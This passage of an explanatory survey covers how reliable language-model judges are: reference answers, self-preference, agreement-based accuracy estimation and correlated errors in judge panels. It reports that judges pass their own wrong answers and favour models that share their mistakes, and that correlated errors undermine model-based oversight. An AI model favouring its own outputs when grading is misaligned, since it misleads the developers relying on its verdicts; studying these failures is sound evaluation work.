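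Six models answered the 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three analysts checked each response against the expert's answer and marked it incorrect if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority verdict, which left 1,036 labelled responses. From these they made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and the other five models answered between 35% and 52% correctly.

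All six models except the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, then acted as judges. Each verdict was a majority vote over five runs. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie.

### Agreement with the experts

When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers without a reference answer, its kappa with the analysts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. Giving it its own answer as the reference lowered kappa on the questions it had got wrong to 0.16, because that reference was incorrect. Giving it the expert's answer instead raised kappa on those questions to 0.83.

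The judges had more trouble when they graded one response at a time. The table gives each judge's kappa on these single responses.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
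| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

On questions they had answered wrong themselves, the judges without a reference answer did little better than chance. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 is uncertain by up to 0.14 either way, because it failed only about 61 of the 200 questions. A second set of prompts gave a similar result, with GPT-4o's kappa at 0.10 without a reference and 0.67 with the expert's answer.

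Part of the drop on single responses may occur because kappa depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of the responses are correct, its kappa is 0.60. If only a tenth are correct, its kappa is 0.28, although the judge is no worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too, so fewer of the responses to them are correct.

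But this can't explain the drop on pairs, which always contain one correct and one incorrect response. It also can't explain the improvement from the expert's answer, because the judge graded the same responses with and without it. GPT-4o could tell most of these responses apart once it had the right answer.

The expert's answer probably helps somewhat less than the figures suggest. The analysts graded against the same answers and were told to treat them as correct, so a judge that sees them will also agree with the analysts on conventions. For one question about a loan-to-value ratio, the expert gets 34.5% by first reducing the property's value by the part of the loan that the lender must retain. Without that subtraction, the ratio is 33.3%. A judge that hasn't seen the expert's answer could accept 33.3% and so disagree with the analysts. Such cases are unlikely to account for a rise from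 0.30 to 0.83, especially since the analysts designed the questions to have unambiguous answers.

### How a good average hides the failure

Someone who tested these judges on the whole set of questions would get the following kappas for single responses:

| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
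| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, Yi's overall kappa was 0.38, although it was only 0.23 on the questions Yi got right and 0.18 on those it got wrong. An overall kappa can be higher than both of its parts if the judge passes more responses to easy questions than to hard ones. In an extreme, imaginary case, the judge picks the responses to pass at random:

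| | Correct responses | Responses passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses to easy questions | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 responses to hard questions | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| All 200 responses | 110 | 120 | 0.43 |

This judge can't distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same kind of question. Its kappa is 0.43 only because it passes more responses on the kinds of question where more responses are correct.

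The same effect can make a useless reference look helpful. When Phi-4 used its own answers as references, its overall kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47, but kappa didn't improve within either group of questions. It went from 0.48 to 0.47 on questions Phi-4 had got right and stayed at 0.03 on those it had got wrong. With these references, Phi-4 probably failed more of the responses to hard questions because they differed from its own wrong answers. Most of those responses were wrong, so overall agreement rose, but Phi-4 also failed correct ones.

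A judge's average accuracy also depends on how many of the questions it can answer. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of responses to questions it can answer and on 55% of the rest. If it can answer 80% of the questions in a test, 83% of its verdicts will be right. If it can answer only 20% of the questions that users later ask, the figure falls to 62%. This is a particular problem when a weaker model grades a stronger one, because the judge can't answer many of the questions worth asking the stronger model. A user also can't ignore the verdicts on those questions, because identifying those questions requires the correct answers.

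A good reference answer can matter more than a good judge. On single responses, the small Qwen model using the experts' answers had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own answers. On pairs, the two had nearly equal F1 scores (0.85 and 0.86), which combine the share of a judge's choices that are correct with the share of correct responses it chooses.

### Wrong, random and machine-written references

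To find out what makes a reference useful, Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers to look much the same but reach a wrong result. The judges then failed most incorrect responses but also many correct ones, because neither matched the altered references. References taken at random from other questions didn't have this effect. A slightly wrong reference was therefore worse than an irrelevant one or none at all.

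The researchers saw GPT-4o pass a correct response despite a wrong reference several times, but never saw the other judges do so. In one case, the altered reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two kinds of American retirement product. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was inaccurate and passed the response.

GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, worked nearly as well as references written by the experts. An expert could therefore check model-written answers instead of spending an hour on each question, although someone must still be able to recognise a correct answer.

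The judge also contributes something beyond the reference. Krumdick and colleagues tried choosing whichever response in a pair was more similar to the expert's answer. Measuring similarity by word overlap gave a kappa of at most 0.28, and the best of five models that compare texts by meaning reached 0.35. Even the worst judge had a higher kappa than either method.

Judges were more likely to pass an incorrect response when it was their own. This held on average with every kind of reference, but the gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer. A model that compares its wrong response with its own wrong answer will usually find that they match. Using the expert's answer reduced both the overall error rate and this gap. Judges' bias toward their own responses probably explains part of the poor agreement on questions they had failed, because one of the six responses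 to each of those questions was the judge's own wrong one.

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had similarly found that models given a reference answer judged answers to short factual questions accurately, even when they had first answered those questions wrongly. These models also showed no significant preference for their own answers.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

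A judge that can't answer a question might still be able to check someone else's answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes only one multiplication. Written reasoning can also make an answer easier to check. A judge can find the error in GPT-4's triangle calculation by noticing that −1 times 3 is −3, not 3, without knowing how to calculate the area of a triangle from its corners.

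The argument is weaker when an answer depends on a fact or a rule. If a response to the telephone question uses the wrong accounting treatment, each line of the calculation may still follow from the one before. The judge can find the mistake only by applying the rule for low-value leases, which it would also need to answer the question.

Krumdick and colleagues' results mostly count against the argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least for finance questions and the models they tested. If checking were much easier, the judges would have graded well on many of the questions they had failed. But GPT-4o could sometimes recognise the better of two answers to a question it had got wrong, since its kappa of 0.30 on pairs is better than chance. Seeing both answers may help because the judge can look for the step where they differ.

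*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that answering and judging are only weakly related. The study tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Mistral families on 21 tasks of 100 questions each. Three mostly weaker models supplied the responses, which the judges graded one at a time without a reference answer.

Their results at first looked like those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.35 on the rest. However, a judge that tends to pass responses can show such a difference without any skill at judging. If 80% of responses are correct on questions the judge can answer and 30% are correct on questions it can't, a judge that passes everything will be right 80% of the time on the first set and 30% on the second. The judges did pass too many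 responses. Averaged over three representative datasets, the share they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Lin, Wei and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the response was correct. For each question, G is 1 if the judge answered it correctly, J is 1 if the judge's verdict was right, and A is 1 if the response was correct. With r for the correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

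r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √([1 − r(G, A)²] · [1 − r(J, A)²])

If r(G, J) is 0.45, r(G, A) is 0.40 and r(J, A) is 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.25 / 0.79, or about 0.31. For the 11 judges on the three datasets, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

A correlation of this size can still mean a large difference in a judge's error rate. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of the questions, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the others. The correlation between answering and judging correctly is then only about 0.27, but the judge's error rate is 15% on the questions it can answer and 40% on the ones it can't. The partial correlation may also understate the link for incorrect responses, because it averages over correct and incorrect ones. A judge that passes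 most responses will be right about most of the correct ones whether or not it knows the answer, so its knowledge makes a difference mainly on the incorrect ones.

The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. A tendency to pass responses can't explain GPT-4o's drop on pairs, where it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. Judges are less reliable on questions they can't answer, but being able to answer a question doesn't make them reliable. On MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on incorrect responses. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was likewise much better at writing proofs than at checking them.

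Lin, Wei and colleagues also gave each judge its own answers as references. This raised the partial correlation by an average of 0.35, so a model's accuracy in answering became a much better guide to its accuracy in judging. On MMLU-Pro, this helped only the judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. A developer without expert answers can use this method with a model known to do well on similar questions, but the model will tend to mark correct responses wrong when its own answer is wrong.

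### Generous judges and incomplete references

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages with and without reference answers, and found that judges without them passed too many incorrect answers. Adding references changed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, though an effect that large was not typical. The changes were generally improvements when checked against a sample of human verdicts. They recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample of questions before using the judge where no references exist.

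Judges that give ratings instead of verdicts have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. Without a reference, the judges mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, and their ratings changed when they repeated the task. If nearly every response gets 8 or 9 out of 10, a user can't tell from the ratings which ones to check.

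*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared giving a judge a reference answer with giving it other kinds of help, using 500 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with a passage of relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The reference answer has an unfair advantage in this test because the correct answers repeat it, so the judge only has to notice the match.

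A reference is less useful when many different responses are acceptable. In another experiment from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge looked for errors in 310 summaries. With a reference summary, it flagged more error-free sentences, perhaps because the reference didn't include the same details. The increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring the verdicts (p = 0.047) but not under another (p = 0.133), so the evidence for harm is weak.

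Incomplete references cause grading errors even on factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading 624 answers against references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. For 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that people judged correct, judges that saw only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

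### References that contradict what the judge has learned

Even a complete and correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do by replacing reference answers with false ones. For example, they changed the reference for the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126, then had each judge grade an answer of 10 and an answer of 126. A judge that follows the reference should pass only 126.

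They made two kinds of swap. A random swap took an answer of the same type, such as a number or a person, from another question. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made of. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference on SciQ, a set of school science questions. Half the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

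| Judge | Before random swap | After random swap | Before plausible swap | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 98.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

The judges disregarded the false references in different ways. After random swaps, GPT-4o failed 86% of the answers that matched the reference, apparently because it had learned that they were false. Qwen2.5-72B more often passed the true answer, doing so in 77% of cases even though the reference contradicted it.

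SciQ covers well-established facts, on which a judge's own knowledge is strong. The effect was smaller for facts that change quickly, and it nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. The judges could therefore do the task, and had trouble only when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

Clearer instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ after random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to use its own knowledge. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been changed from Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and marked the answer that matched it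 as incorrect. With plausible swaps, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current judges that larger models don't overcome. Their results support the point about size, but the problem seems to be smaller in newer reasoning models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary one.

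The experiment also measures whether a judge follows the reference, which is different from whether it judges correctly. Every replacement was false, so a judge that rejected "Bing Russell" was right about the book. Failing to follow the reference matters when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, for example because the answer has changed since the judge was trained. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o followed the experts' answers on questions it had got wrong, which is why its agreement with the analysts improved so much. Its own answers to those questions were often calculated, and it may abandon a calculated answer more readily than a familiar fact. The experts' references also included the full working.

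A judge that follows references closely will also follow wrong ones. If it had used GPT-4's original answer to the triangle question as its reference, it would have marked every response that gave the correct area of 3 as wrong.

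## Inferring accuracy from agreement among several models

The judges in the finance study needed an expert's answer to grade well on questions they had got wrong, but an older idea needs no expert. If several models answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, each model's accuracy can be worked out from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for medical records, where several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true value.

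### From agreement rates to accuracies

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p and q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and rearranging gives

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each factor on the right is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right.

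Agreement between two models isn't enough to determine their accuracies, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. A third model adds two more equations and only one more unknown. For the same reason, *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends using three observers to assess medical diagnoses.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, agree at these rates:

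| Pair | Agreement rate | 2 × agreement rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only A's accuracy, p:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If all three models reversed every answer, they would agree exactly as often as before. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) rules out the negative root by assuming that more than half of the models do better than chance. It also extends the method to models whose accuracy depends on whether the true answer is yes or no.

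The estimates need a fair number of questions. With 500 questions, a measured agreement rate is typically off by about two percentage points. If B and C appeared to agree on 60% of the questions instead of 62%, A's estimated accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement among models with logical constraints, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

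### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Dawid and Skene estimated the accuracies and the unknown answers together, using an algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM). EM starts with a guess at each model's accuracy and then alternates between two steps.

The first step computes the probability of each possible answer to every question. Suppose models A, B and C have current accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and A says yes while B and C say no. The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is no. The probability of yes is therefore 0.054 / 0.110, or 49%, so A's vote nearly outweighs the other two.

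In the second step, the algorithm re-estimates each model's accuracy. A gets credit for 0.49 of a correct answer on this question, and B and C get 0.51 each. A model's new estimated accuracy is its average credit over all the questions. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The full version gives each model several error rates. For judges that pass or reject responses, *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version with separate accuracies on correct and incorrect responses, which amount to a true positive rate and a false positive rate estimated without labels. This still leaves the problem of reversed answers, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

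### When every model makes the same mistake

The calculation fails if the models share mistakes. If A, B and C all give the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions and behave as before on the rest, their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696.

| Model | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The models have become much less accurate, but their estimated accuracies have gone up. The ranking is still correct.

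The probabilities for individual answers are even further off. The three models give the same answer on 60.8% of the questions and are all correct on 40.3%, so only 66% of their unanimous answers are right, whereas these estimates imply 99.5%.

The three agreement rates can't reveal shared errors, because some set of accuracies fits them exactly. A fourth model can help, since six agreement rates then have to fit four accuracies, but shared errors can still go undetected. If four models share a wrong answer on a fifth of the questions and are each 80% accurate on the rest, every pair agrees equally often. The rates fit an accuracy of 85% perfectly, while the true figure is 64%. The only sign of the shared errors is that all four models agree on 52.9% of the questions instead of the expected 52.1%.

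Models can also violate the assumption without sharing a misconception. Suppose three models know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess independently on the other half. Each is right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%, because the models tend to be wrong on the same hard questions.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent when advisers haven't communicated, or when algorithms have different designs or sources of information. Language models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to make nearly independent errors.

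### Nine small models as a jury

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (October 2026), Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues applied a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method to nine language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Of the 1,560 test questions, 1,440 were multiple-choice: 600 from ARC-Challenge (school science), 600 from HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and 240 from MMLU. The other 120 were GSM8K mathematics problems, which the models answered by writing out a solution.

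Each model had a single reliability, the probability that it gives the correct answer. The researchers assumed that its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other candidates. Every model answered each question eight times, and the estimation went as follows:

1. Give every model a reliability of 0.6.
2. For each question, use the current reliabilities to compute the probability of each candidate answer.
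3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no reliability changes by more than one ten-millionth, or for 200 rounds.

To answer a new question, each model's vote gets a weight based on its reliability, π, and the number of other candidate answers, m:

weight = ln[πm / (1 − π)]

With four options, a model with a reliability of 75% has a weight of 2.20, equal to the combined weight of two models at 50%. A model at 25%, which is chance, has a weight of zero. The weakest model in the study had an estimated reliability of 23%, so its votes counted slightly against the answers it gave. Each model's weight is divided among the candidate answers according to its eight samples, and the candidate with the highest total is selected.

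Rozza and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, agreement determines the reliabilities uniquely when every question has the same number of options, at least three. The proof requires at least three models whose reliability differs from chance, but it doesn't assume that any model does better than chance. It uses how often three models agree as well as how often two do. For example, with three options, any two models agree on half of the questions if all the models are right two-thirds of the time, and also if they are all always wrong. But three models agree on 30.6% of the questions in the first case and 25% in the second. With only two options, three-way agreement adds no information to the pairwise rates, so yes-or-no questions need the extra assumption.

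This proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, so it doesn't cover shared errors. It also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the right solution. The researchers tested the jury on every group of three of the nine models. When they counted a model's eight samples as one piece of evidence instead of eight, the estimation failed for 58 of the 84 groups. It gave every model a reliability below chance and chose answers that were right only 15.8% of the time. Counting the samples separately prevented this failure in every group they tried.

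### Accuracy with and without labels

The researchers estimated the reliabilities on half of the questions, without using the answer key, and tested the jury on the other half. They averaged the results over ten splits. For comparison, they used the answer key to measure each model's accuracy on the first half and put those accuracies into the same voting rule.

| Method | Uses labels? | Accuracy |
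|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Jury, one answer per model | No | 72.3% |
| Weights from measured accuracy, one answer per model | Yes | 73.0% |
| Equal weights, eight samples per model | No | 71.4% |
| Weights from measured accuracy, eight samples per model | Yes | 76.2% |
| Jury, eight samples per model | No | 76.9% |
| Best single model | Yes, to identify it | 75.0% |

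The jury did about as well without labels as the same rule did with them, leading by 0.6 percentage points. The 95% interval, which allows for variation in fitting the weights, runs from −0.6 to +2.0. This is no evidence that labels would have improved the choice of answers, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Labels might help more if used to learn different weights for different kinds of question.

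Most of the jury's advantage over the best single model came from mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, the best model overall, was right on only 59.8% of the GSM8K problems in the test halves, compared with the jury's 79.8%. The two had almost the same accuracy on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When each model gave only one answer, the jury did worse than Qwen alone. But a user without labels might not know which model is best, and doesn't need to know in order to use the jury.

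### Choosing an answer and knowing how likely it is to be right

The jury chose answers well but was badly calibrated. Its confidence in its chosen answers averaged 99.1%, yet only 76.9% of those answers were right, with an expected calibration error of 0.223.

Counting eight samples from one model as independent evidence can cause overconfidence in their shared answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with four options. One answer makes its choice 4.5 times as likely as any other option. Eight identical answers, counted as independent, would make it 4.5⁸, or about 168,000, times as likely, even though repetition is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

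If the reliabilities are held fixed, multiplying all the evidence by eight doesn't change which answer wins, but it pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's samples as one piece of evidence, accuracy was almost the same, at 76.7%, while average confidence fell to 91.7%. The remaining 15 points of overconfidence must have other causes, and shared errors are a likely one.

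The researchers used the answer key to check for shared errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was no smaller for models from different families (11.6 points) than for models with the same pretraining lineage (10.3 points).

They then tried to model shared errors. They gave each question a possible "lure", a wrong answer that several models might give, and estimated how susceptible each model was to it. With eight samples per model, this lowered accuracy to 76.2% when the lure applied to related models and 76.4% when it applied to all nine. With one answer per model, it made almost no difference. The algorithm uses only the models' agreement, so it has little basis for distinguishing a shared correct answer from a shared lure.

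Two earlier methods for estimating accuracy from agreement were also better at ranking models than at estimating how accurate each one was. On the multiple-choice questions, both ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between the estimated and true orders. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points for one method and 10 for the other. Weighting votes by these estimates can still pick good answers, because voting depends mainly on which models are better than others, but the estimates are too high to show how often the answers are right.

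### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurements. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looks at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
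| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independent mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked them.

The random baseline exaggerates how unusual it is for two models to choose the same wrong answer. Some wrong options are much more tempting than others, so two people answering independently would also choose the same one more than a third of the time. But agreement on a wrong answer raises the accuracy estimates just as much whether it comes from a tempting option or from shared training data.

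The figures also leave out the questions that the second model got right, so they don't mean that it repeats 60% of the first model's errors. In the sampling tests, a different model often avoided an error that the first one made repeatedly. Asking another model can therefore catch many errors, even when the errors that remain are strongly correlated.

Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Raw agreement makes accurate models look alike, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure corrects for this as Cohen's kappa does, and also uses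 the probabilities that models give to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable when events are uncertain. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would differ from both forecasts by the same amount.

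Correlations between the errors of pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems. Because the count is small, the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. No method that chooses among the models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

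### Panels of judges

A developer who distrusts one judge may use several and take a majority vote. If the judges' errors are correlated, the extra votes add less information than their number suggests. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 items from MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the most common choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number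 of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The last column gives an estimate of how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had made independent errors.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority vote of nine | Dawid–Skene | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
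| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four tests, but a developer would need labels to identify that judge.

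All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items. Agreement therefore helps a user decide which verdicts to check first, as it does with repeated samples from one model, but the user can't infer the probability of an error from it.

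Many of the items were ambiguous by design, so a judge that disagrees with the most common human label isn't always wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench:

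| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mistakes in the labels could account for some of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges each made independent errors on 5% of the pairs, their measured error correlation would be about 0.40, because all three would usually appear to be wrong when the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference for the less accurate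 open models, but wrong labels matter more for accurate judges because they make so few mistakes of their own.

Adding the five small models to the six larger ones doubled the number of effective votes, because the two groups made different mistakes. But it raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three best judges alone. The number of effective votes describes how much the average vote varies by chance, so it can't predict a panel's accuracy.

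Dependence among the judges' votes matters more when a developer uses a panel to compare two systems. If ten judges each compare the systems on 100 questions, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent will overstate the certainty of the result. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and tested each sample twice, once counting every vote separately and once counting each pair once. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant only when every vote was counted separately.

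Correlated errors also distort the scores that a single judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same errors. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

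Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges that graded free-text answers without a reference. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obvious form of this bias, but the judge may still share many of the candidate model's mistakes.

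## Correcting a judge with a small set of expert labels

An expert who grades some of the same responses as a judge can measure the judge's errors directly, including those that agreement among models can't reveal because all the models make them. The expert's labels give the judge's true and false positive rates (the shares of correct and of incorrect responses it passes), which are enough to correct its overall pass rate.

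### The standard correction

A judge's passes include some correct responses and some incorrect ones:

pass rate = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also give some false positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

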